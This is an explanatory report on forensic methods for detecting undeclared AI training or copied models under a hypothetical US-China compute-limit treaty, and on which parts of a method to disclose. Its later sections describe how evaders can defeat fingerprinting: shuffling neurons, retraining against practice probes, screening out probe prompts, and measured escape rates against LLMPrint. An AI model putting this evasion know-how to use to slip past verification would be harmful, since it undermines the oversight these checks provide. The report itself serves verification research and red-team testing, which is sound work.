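# Publishing or withholding the methods used to detect undeclared AI training

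## What a forensic finding is and why its method is hard to share

Model forensics means working out, from a finished AI model, who trained it, how, and from what. Companies can use it in disputes over copied models, and a government could use it to argue that a rival failed to declare a model it had trained. Other governments will want to know how the accuser reached that conclusion, but an explanation detailed enough to convince them may also show future violators what to change to avoid detection.

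### Models and the traces of their training

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually start with pre-training on a vast amount of text, which gives the model its general abilities. They then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning for particular tasks.

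Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the additions and multiplications the chips perform. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ FLOP.

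Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns much of the original's behaviour without copying its weights. A fine-tuned copy and a distilled model may therefore answer questions in much the same way, though only the fine-tuned copy started from the original's weights.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that nobody can reverse such a release and that anyone can modify the weights. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. An open release lets forensic examiners inspect the weights, but it also lets anyone else alter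 them.

Documentation is a poor guide to where these models come from. On Hugging Face, the main public repository, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody checks it. More than 60% of models there name no parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Researchers therefore look for a fingerprint, a measurable feature that a model's descendants share and unrelated models do not. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares weights, and in tests it distinguished altered descendants of a model from models that had only learned to imitate it. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs instead, so it also applies to models with no weights in common. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to determine which model came from which without access to the weights. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) aims to help owners detect that somebody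 has distilled their model.

All of this work concerns how models are related to each other. A limit on training would more likely concern computation, where the evidence is weaker. An analyst who holds the weights can count them, but the rule of thumb for estimating computation also requires the amount of training text, which the weights file does not record. Even on how models are related, *Training Leaves Traces* warns that its scores do not by themselves prove provenance or wrongdoing, and that examiners should combine them with release records and human review.

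### What a limit on training might forbid

The most detailed public draft of such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead only after the state had reported it, handed over the code and data for review, and obtained written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

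The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and would also cover distillation, since that adjusts weights too. The draft separately caps further training of models that predate the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can stop large modifications of them.

A state could breach these rules by carrying out a training run large enough to be banned, or by failing to report a smaller one that might have been approved. The second breach is much easier to hide. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Forensic analysts would therefore most likely encounter unreported runs of modest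 size. Even these could have grave consequences, because the draft's penalties start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development.

No international agreement that limits AI training is in force as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for theirs did not exist, and recent diplomacy between Washington and Beijing has not come near it:

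- In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and to a safety channel, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- The dialogue covers the exchange of testing practices and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as coming without any commitment to slow development.
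- At their November summit in Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how even that will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

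Undeclared training, in the sense of a treaty violation, is a hypothetical offence for now. But forensic claims already matter in disputes over licences and copying, including the 2026 US accusations against Chinese companies. There is also some demand for the tools a treaty would need. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace frontier development.

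### Forensics among the other ways of checking

Most published proposals for verifying a limit focus on chips and data centers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons: frontier training needs enormous computing power, the hardware is physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also judges that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify those workings to another party.

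*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. A state can use five of them without the suspect's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspectors could also visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers if the suspect lets them in, and chips could report their own location or use if manufacturers built in the means. Neither this list nor the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) include the analysis of released models. Those layers rely on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people, from whistleblowers to spies, and the paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. The newest survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026),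 sorts the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and finds that they vary in maturity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that most of the mechanisms it surveys would need years of research before they could be used, and that secret data centres may be hard to find. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) stresses that observation from outside can show broadly what a rival has invested in chips and power, but not reliably what the rival computes. Forensics can partly fill this gap when a model is released, because the model is a product of those computations and a foreign analyst can study it at home without asking anyone's permission.

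Forensic analysis works only if somebody releases the model or at least lets outsiders query it. If a state trains in secret and keeps the model to itself, analysts have nothing to examine. Forensics also comes late, because an examination can begin only once a model exists, whereas Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Like satellite imagery, forensics is therefore best used as a supplement. It can contradict a false declaration or help inspectors decide where to look, but it cannot replace inspections or chip monitoring.

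### States A and B

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have joined an agreement with the thresholds described above. A company in B releases an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. B has reported no training run because, it says, the company only fine-tuned an older public model and used well under 10²² FLOP. A's analysts compare the two models' weights and find no sign that the new model descends from the older one. They conclude that the company trained its model from scratch, guess that this took about 2 trillion tokens of text, and arrive at 10²³ FLOP, ten times the reporting threshold. A publicly accuses B of undeclared training. B denies it, and third states, meaning governments that are neither accuser nor accused, ask A how it knows.

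A's announcement is a finding, which is a stated conclusion about a particular model. A says that the two models are unrelated, that this is because the company trained its model from scratch, and that the training was large enough to require a report. B can dispute each of these claims. It could argue that heavy fine-tuning removed the similarity between the models, or that the company distilled its model from another one, which would also leave no shared weights and might have needed far less computation. B could also say that the figure of 2 trillion tokens, which is an estimate, is wrong. Third states can download the model and look up what B declared, but without the method they cannot judge between these accounts.

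They have good reason to ask how often the method errs. It can flag a model that complies with the agreement (a false positive) or pass one that breaches it (a false negative). When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose A screens 1,000 released models, of which 5 breach the agreement, with a method that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 14 models, and about 10 of those will be compliant.

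Published error rates also need careful reading. In studies of model lineage, a missed family relationship normally counts as a false negative. In the dispute between A and B, the absence of a relationship is the evidence against B, so missing one produces a false accusation.

Third states would rerun the method on B's model, and then on models whose history nobody disputes, to see how often it gives a wrong answer. Their verdict often decides whether the finding has consequences, since sanctions that only A applies may have little effect. Many lack the specialists for this work and would have to borrow them.

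B would search the method for mistakes. If B is innocent, this may be its only way to clear itself, because it can hardly rebut a measurement it cannot see. It might show, for instance, that the method also misses other models whose descent from the same parent is well documented.

A's allies start with more trust in it and may accept a private briefing, but they still have to defend any joint sanctions at home. They may also want to run the method on models that concern them more than B's does. Each ally that receives the method adds to the risk of a leak.

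Evaders are developers or states that alter a model so that forensic methods miss it. If they had the method, they could change a model, run the test and repeat until the model passed, before releasing it. An investigator would see only the final version.

These audiences overlap, which makes selective disclosure difficult. B is owed a chance to answer the charge, but it also has the strongest motive to evade detection next time. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" in verification generally, in which a state that opens itself up to prove its compliance may become less secure. The accuser in a forensic case faces a similar problem, because the details that let outsiders find A's false positives may also help evaders escape detection.

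If A keeps the method to itself, its finding will be "harder for third parties to verify", a weakness that Baker and colleagues identify in national intelligence. Third parties will then have to judge the finding by A's reputation, and B's friends will give it little weight.

A has four basic options:

- It can publish the method in full, so that anyone can repeat the examination and anyone can practise against it.
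- It can withhold the method and announce only the conclusion, which protects the technique and asks everyone else to take A's word.
- It can release the method in stages, giving different parts to different groups or at different times.
- It can place the method in escrow, which means depositing it with a trusted third party that may examine or run it but not publish it.

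## The parts of a detection method and which of them must stay secret

State A does not have to treat its method as a single secret. A forensic method has several parts, and A can decide about each of them separately:

- The principle is the idea behind the method, for instance that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights nearly unchanged.
- The algorithm and code turn that idea into a procedure that gives a score.
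- The reference models and the threshold turn the score into a verdict. Examiners score models whose history nobody disputes and set the threshold so that it separates related models from unrelated ones.
- The probe set is the list of inputs that the examiner feeds to a model. Some methods have none, and others have a different ingredient that the examiner could keep secret in the same way.
- The error rates record how often the method gave a wrong answer on models of known history.
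- The raw results are the scores and outputs behind one particular finding.

An outsider who has the score but not the reference models can badly misread it. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied REEF, a published method that compares the internal activity of two models, to 672 pairs of unrelated models. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, yet all 672 pairs scored higher than that, with an average of 0.73. A third state that saw only a score of 0.73 and the 0.5 threshold would wrongly conclude that two unrelated models were related.

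Overall error rates are safe to publish, since they contain nothing an evader can use. A breakdown by type of alteration is more sensitive, because it shows where the method is weakest. Raw results are sensitive when the probes are secret, because a model's answers often reveal the probes. In that case A can publish the overall score and withhold the individual answers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

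In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people know how a cipher works for that to stay secret for long, but a key is short and easy to replace. Cryptographers later added that outsiders find mistakes in systems they can study.

That second reason holds in forensics. Because REEF was public, Tang and colleagues could trace part of its trouble to its similarity formula. They gave the formula two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, and it returned 0.976 out of 1. A corrected version returned 0.001. Unrelated language models still scored 0.65 on average after the correction, so it did not fix REEF. An accuser who kept such a method secret might never have learned of either problem.

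A keyed method is the forensic counterpart of a cipher with a key. Its owner can publish everything except one secret part, usually the probe set. Tang and colleagues designed their method, TrFP, this way, assuming that the evader has the original model and knows the algorithm but not the probes.

The comparison with ciphers is inexact because an evader does not have to discover the key. Knowing how a good cipher works does not help someone read a message without the key, but a secret probe set is only a sample from a wider range of possible inputs. TrFP's tests, for example, used 200 texts from ToxiGen, a public dataset. An evader could draw another 200 texts from ToxiGen, alter the model until it passes on those, and hope that it also passes on the secret ones. How often this works varies between methods and has to be tested by experiment.

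A key is also harder to keep secret in forensics than in cryptography. Two armies that share a cipher never need to show the key to anyone else, but State A has to convince third states of its findings. Those states cannot repeat the examination without the probes, and they might leak the probes if they had them. If B's model is available only through B's own servers, B can record each probe the first time A uses it.

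Secrecy also lets the accuser cheat. Suppose a method wrongly flags 1% of innocent models with any given probe set. If A tries 100 independent probe sets on an innocent model, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A could then present that set as its key. To prevent this, A would have to fix its probe set before the examination in a way that others can check later. For example, A could publish a commitment, which is a short code that matches only one document.

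Forensics is easier than cryptography in one respect. An old message may need to stay secret for decades, but A can reveal its probes once it has examined a copy of the model that someone else has already downloaded. B cannot alter that copy, so revealing the probes does not weaken that case. It does weaken future cases, but only slightly if A can easily make new probes and evaders gain little from seeing the old ones.

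### Comparing weights

The method in *Training Leaves Traces*, called Centered Residual Signatures, has no key at all. It relies on the fact that a language model is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. Part of each block consists of two tables of weights. The table W_in converts the block's input, a list of d numbers, into a longer list of intermediate values, one for each artificial neuron. The table W_out converts these back into d numbers. The method multiplies the two tables:

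M = W_out × W_in

Someone who wants to disguise a copied model can shuffle its neurons. This reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out, so both tables look different although the model behaves exactly as before. If P is the shuffle and Pᵀ reverses it, the new product is (W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in), which still equals M because the shuffle and its reversal cancel. Rescaling fails for the same reason. In some types of model, an evader can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out of it without changing the model's behaviour, but the doubling and halving also cancel in the product.

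M cannot serve as a fingerprint yet, because training pushes it in a similar direction in every model. Part of M comes to resemble the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A test based on that part alone did slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore subtracts it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. The remainder is specific to one model and its descendants. The examiner scales each block's R to a standard length, pairs the most similar blocks of the two models, and averages the similarity over all pairs. The average is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models.

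In tests on the LLaMA-2 family, two ordinary fine-tuned versions scored 0.995 and 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven models of the same shape that other developers trained independently all scored below 0.001. Shuffling the neurons of fine-tuned models from four families removed more than 93% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights, but changed the new score by less than one ten-millionth.

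The threshold is the highest score among the unrelated reference models. With n such models, the chance that another unrelated model scores higher than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). With seven, that is 12.5%, which seems weak given how wide the gap is. To lower the bound to 1%, A would need 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and few shapes have that many.

This guarantee limits false claims that two models are related, but the danger for B is a missed relationship. Third states therefore need to know how low a true descendant can score after heavy retraining. Code Llama's score of 0.336 is a useful example, but A should add many more such cases to its reference models. The method also works only on models with the same number of blocks and width, and it cannot show which of two related models came first.

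To repeat the examination, an outsider needs the two sets of weights, the code and the reference models, but no probes or training data. For open-weight models, anyone can obtain all three.

Other weight methods are similar in this respect:

- Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, first work out how to line up the weights of two models and then measure their similarity. Their method classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly, in under 30 seconds per computation on one graphics card.
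- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, multiply pairs of tables from a different part of each block, the attention mechanism, and compare the products' singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs in different directions. Their method can compare models with different numbers of blocks, and the code is public.

Methods that compare weights have no obvious key. Examiners could keep secret which weights they compare, but an evader who removes the similarity from all the weights removes it from those too. If A has its own weight-comparison method that nobody else knows, the secret is the algorithm itself, which Kerckhoffs warned against.

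### Comparing behaviour

In a method that compares answers, the obvious key is the set of questions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which uses about 300 prompts built for one base model. Each prompt targets a random pair of words. It starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and continues with a string of characters that a search program adjusts until the base model is slightly more likely to output one word of the pair than the other.

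Before a model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, z. The search program looks for the string that minimises

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(z) − z⁺)

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores of the two chosen words, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the sum runs over all other words, and α and β are weights that the examiner sets. The expression −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen word, while α|z⁺ − z⁻| keeps the preference slight. The part with β keeps all the other words out of contention, so that small changes to the model do not drown out the comparison. The preference has to be slight because unrelated models may share a strong one. A narrow preference between two random words is more like an accident of one model's training, and its descendants tend to inherit it.

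The examiner then gives the 300 prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it has the same preference as the base model. If the model's interface shows the probability of each word, one query per prompt is enough. Otherwise, the examiner sends each prompt about 100 times and counts the answers. To set the threshold, the examiner takes the average agreement between unrelated models and the base model and adds a chosen number of standard deviations.

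Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and 693 altered versions of them. With access to output probabilities, it identified 90% to 97% of the fine-tuned descendants, depending on the base model, and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of unrelated models. With only text answers, it identified 87% to 96% of the descendants and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Most of the descendants it missed scored much worse on standard tests than the model they came from.

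The code is public, but the prompts and word pairs are secret. Making a new set for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 60 hours on a single graphics card, so A could make a new one for every case. Secrecy matters because attackers who knew the prompts could evade the test completely, while those who had to invent their own mostly could not. To run the check, an outsider needs the prompts, the base model, access to the suspect model and a set of unrelated models. The check takes 14 seconds with probabilities and about 28 minutes without them.

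TrFP needs the model's weights because it uses the model's internal representations. The examiner feeds in 200 secret texts and tracks how each one's representation changes from layer to layer. For every layer, the method records how large the change is, how this differs from the layer before, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. These are all lengths and distances, so reordering the model's internal values doesn't change them. At a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs in its main test.

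Models can behave similarly without one being descended from the other. *TokenPrint* has no key, since its developers published all 250 probes. It found an average similarity of 0.48 between models that shared training data but no weights, and only 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their own base models, though each figure rests on just three pairs. Anyone who uses a behavioural method to claim descent should therefore include models trained on the same data among the references. The unrelated models in LLMPrint's tests were versions of other base models, so its low false positive rate may not hold for models that learned from the same text.

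### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, set out to design a test that would work without any secrets. Language models remember the text they saw late in training slightly better than the text they saw early. In this they are a little like a palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped clean and written on again, with the older writing still faintly visible.

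Developers normally shuffle their training data. If the developer of an older model has kept a record of the shuffled order, an examiner can use it to test whether a newer model descends from the older one. The examiner takes a sample of the old training texts and measures the probability that the newer model assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. If the newer model was developed independently of the older one, any correlation must be due to chance, because the random order was used only to train the older model.

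The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. For n texts and a correlation of ρ, the examiner can calculate it from

t = ρ × √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts gives t = 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. The same correlation over a million texts gives t = 10, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, so examiners can make the test more sensitive by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of an unrelated model.

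Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. According to the documentation of one widely used Pythia model, its developers trained it on a version of their dataset without duplicates, but the test indicates that they used the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A variant of the test needs only text written by the suspect model, but it requires either several hundred thousand words or compute-intensive retraining of the older model.

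This method is the best for persuading a sceptic, since its false positive rate follows from the shuffling and does not depend on a choice of reference models. It needs no key, but an outsider does need the training order, which many developers would rather not disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, so that third parties can run the test on that part.

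In the case of A and B, the test would mainly help B. If the developer of the older public model has published its training order, B can use the test to show that the company's model descends from the older one. A very low p-value would be strong evidence against A's claim that the company trained from scratch, but a high one would not prove A right, because the test can miss a real descendant if the examiner uses too little text or the retraining was heavy.

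### Distillation

If B says that its company distilled the model from another one, comparing weights will not settle the matter. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method called SCOUT that tries to identify the teacher, meaning the model whose outputs the developer used for training. It works from text alone:

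1. The examiner gives the same prompts to the suspect and to several candidate teachers.
2. A program replaces every word in the answers with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three, four and five of these.
3. The average counts for each teacher form its profile. The program drops the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between the teachers.
4. The program measures how far each of the suspect's answers is from each profile. It then subtracts the average distance of the other teachers' answers to the same prompt, and divides the overall result by the usual spread of such distances.
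5. The teacher with the lowest result is the best match. If the runner-up is too close, SCOUT gives no verdict.

Step 4 matters because some teachers write in such an ordinary style that almost any model seems close to them.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that were made by further training two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. It identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all twelve, with each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly gave a different answer for the two base models used for the distillation. An older method that compares the suspect model with an earlier version of it did well on mathematical prompts when given the version from before the distillation. When given only a later version, it identified at most three of the twelve.

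An outsider needs the prompts, the code and answers from all the candidate teachers. Since companies change and withdraw their models, A should save the teachers' answers during the examination. The prompts could serve as a secret key, but probably a weak one. SCOUT detects general habits of phrasing that appear in both mathematics and conversation, so an evader can practise on almost any prompts.

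SCOUT can only name a teacher that is in the pool. When it gives no verdict, the suspect may still have learned from a model outside the pool, or from one of two candidates with similar outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that uses the suspect's weights to generate test inputs, then compares the suspect's outputs with those of each teacher. They tested it on image classifiers and image generators, so their results don't yet show whether it works on language models.

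### The amount of computation

State A also has to show that the training was large enough to need a report, and fingerprints help little with that. The similarity *TokenPrint* measured between two Pythia models was already substantial after 0.7% of their training, peaked after about 6% and then declined, so a strong fingerprint does not indicate a long training run.

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a large database of AI models, and its guide *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate the computation used to train a model. Analysts can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. Or they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training computation is known. Epoch AI gives each estimate a margin of error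 that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The margin is a factor of 3 in either direction when developers have reported the details, 10 when some details are ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges.

State A's figure of 10²³ FLOP depends on a guess about the amount of training text, so it probably belongs in the weakest category. A factor of 31 in either direction gives a range of about 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B had nothing to report if the true figure is at the bottom of that range, but broke the outright ban if it is at the top.

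The model is on record as having 8 billion weights, so by the rule of thumb, B's company crossed the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP if it trained on more than about 210 billion tokens. A can therefore make its case without defending its guess of 2 trillion tokens, by showing that nobody could have made so capable a model from scratch with a tenth as much text.

Test scores are the natural evidence for this, but they give only rough estimates. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much computation was used to train 11 models whose developers had not disclosed it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its other figures. Distillation makes such estimates less reliable, because a model that learns from a stronger one can score well with little computation of its own. A should look for signs of distillation before relying on test scores.

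Training figures for open models usually come from their developers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares that model's training computation with that of several others, using numbers from public reports and model cards. For Qwen3.5, it had to assume that the model was trained on as much text as its developer had reported for Qwen3. Relying on developers' figures is reasonable for a research comparison, but useless when the developer is under suspicion.

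Researchers have extracted some related information from finished models:

- The method in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images somebody used to fine-tune an image generator. It works on LoRA fine-tuning, which stores its changes in small separate tables, and the overall size of the numbers in those tables is a good guide to the number of images.
- *WARP* (2026) recovers the *proportions* of different kinds of training data from the weights of two small language models, BERT and GPT-2-Small.
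- Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate such proportions from a model's vocabulary, with average errors as low as 3%.
- *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to find public text that can stand in for a model's unknown fine-tuning data.

Only the LoRA method estimates an amount, and it does so for small fine-tuning sets.

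The weights may hold a more direct trace of the length of training. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each training step. If a weight receives no other updates, its final value depends only on its starting value and the number of steps. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI model Astra reversed this shrinkage, which totaled only about 0.02%, through all 392 steps of one training run. Developers often release weights rounded to 16 bits, which would erase a difference that small. Large training runs also have far more steps and a changing shrinkage rate. The idea is worth testing, but it can't yet support an accusation.

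Detection is easier if the developer cooperates. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. An inspector could use it to check the whole run, although repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) lists the tricks such checks have to catch, such as secretly starting from an already trained model to hide part of the computation.

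A full repetition would not even give a clear answer without the original starting values because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights if they start from different random values. Short stretches can be repeated almost exactly, however, so Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick checks of the model's behaviour during training with occasional demands to replay part of the run. They have tested the system on models with up to 2 billion weights.

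B's company may not have kept such records, but A could use its forensic finding to ask for them, which is easier to justify than an immediate accusation. A's estimate of the computation uses no secret key, and A must show the arithmetic to persuade anyone. A may still need to withhold any intelligence it holds about B's chips or data centres to protect its source.

### Which parts can be public

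The table below applies to current methods. "Yes" means a part can be public with little harm, usually because the developers have already published it. If A has an unpublished weight method, the first row does not apply, because releasing its code and threshold would give evaders everything they need to practise against it.

| Method | Principle | Algorithm and code | Reference models and threshold | Probe set or other key | Error rates | Raw results for one case |
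|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered Residual Signatures (weights) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has none | Yes | Yes |
| LLMPrint (behaviour) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, until A has finished with that set of prompts | Yes | Overall score only, while the prompts are secret |
| TrFP (internal behaviour) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, until A has finished with that set of texts | Yes | Overall score only, while the texts are secret |
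| Palimpsestic test (training order) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs none, but the developer may release only part of the training order | Yes | Yes, for the released part |
| SCOUT (distillation) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the teachers' saved answers | Yes, since secrecy adds little | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has none | Yes, as a range | Yes, except for secret intelligence |

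## Testing how much each disclosed part helps an evader

State A can measure how much a disclosure would help an evader before it discloses anything. It can ask teams of specialists to play the evader, give each team a different amount of information about the method, and compare how often their models escape detection. Developers of detection methods have run small versions of this test, and one result suggests that publishing everything except the key is risky.

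### Setting up the test

A needs a collection of models whose history it knows and which its method identifies correctly, such as documented descendants of a public model. Every team receives the same models, computing budget and deadline, and tries to alter the models so that the method no longer recognises them. Only the briefing differs:

- The control team knows nothing about the method and makes ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning the models or compressing them.
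- The principle team knows the general idea, for example that the method asks unusual questions and compares the answers.
- The algorithm team also has the code, the reference models and the threshold.
- The key team has everything, including the probe set.

The teams must have different members, since nobody can forget an algorithm after reading it. A needs the control team because some models escape detection by accident, as a few of the fine-tuned descendants in LLMPrint's tests did. The key team should work with a practice key that A makes in the same way as the real one, so that A never shares the real key.

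For each team, A records the share of models that escape, the quality they lose and the computation the team uses. The share means little on its own, because anyone can escape detection by wrecking the model. A should therefore decide in advance how much damage an evader would accept, and measure that damage with tests the teams have not seen. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) set a good precedent in *WoE Wrote It?*, where they attacked a watermark of their own design. They decided beforehand that an attack would count as a success only if detection fell below 50% and the model lost no more accuracy than it would through harmless fine-tuning.

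Let e be the share of models that escape within the agreed limits on damage and computation. The cost of each disclosure is then a simple difference:

cost of publishing the algorithm = e(algorithm team) − e(principle team)

cost of revealing the key = e(key team) − e(algorithm team)

Small tests give only rough estimates. If none of 30 altered models escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that bound to 1%, A would need about 300 models. The teams would also need to alter them in different ways, because 300 models altered in the same way are not much better than one.

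A should also have its teams try to fake a family relationship between models. In tests of these methods, evaders usually try to hide one, as someone who had copied a model would. But a company like B's would want a model trained from scratch to look like a descendant of the older public model. A method could be very good at exposing hidden relationships and still fail to detect a fake one.

A can publish the resulting rates but should withhold the altered models and the teams' notes, which evaders could use as a manual.

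### Evading tests of behaviour

Hu and colleagues ran the clearest published test that varies how much the attacker knows. They attacked their own method, LLMPrint, which relies on secret prompts and word pairs, using descendants of Llama-3-8B that it had already identified correctly.

| What the evaders knew | Still identified | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| The method, its settings and the instruction that opens every prompt | 16.7% | 83.3% |
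| All of this, plus the secret prompts and word pairs | 0% | 100% |

Learning the details of the method raised the evaders' escape rate by 80 percentage points, and learning the key raised it by only another 17. The percentages are consistent with a test on as few as 30 models. If only 30 were tested, the true escape rate could be from about 66% to 93% for evaders who knew the method, and as high as 17% for those who knew only the general idea. Even so, the difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

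Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is highly robust, and they consider the middle row unrealistically generous to the evader. But they published the opening instruction and the default settings in their paper, and their code is public. Anyone who uses LLMPrint as published should expect evaders to know these details, and keeping the prompts secret gives little protection against such evaders.

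A could try to recover the protection of the first row by choosing its own instruction and settings and treating them as part of the key. It should then repeat the test, because the least informed evaders had to guess both, and the results do not show which one hindered them. A should also replace the published word list. The list has 20 categories of 20 words, and both words of a pair come from the same category, so there are at most 3,800 possible pairs.

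The published results for these attacks include detection rates but not the damage to the models, which may have been considerable. When LLMPrint had access to output probabilities, the descendants that escaped it by accident dropped by an average of 5 to 20 percentage points on the worst of three standard tests, depending on the base model. If the deliberate escapes did as much damage, many evaders would not want the resulting models. The computation required is unlikely to stop them, since a set of practice prompts takes an evader about as little computation as it takes the owner.

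Evaders who know only the general idea might try to block the prompts instead. Hu and colleagues tested two programs that screen a model's inputs for suspicious text. One let through 95% of LLMPrint's prompts and the other let through 81%. The prompts that got through were enough to identify at least 92% of the fine-tuned descendants.

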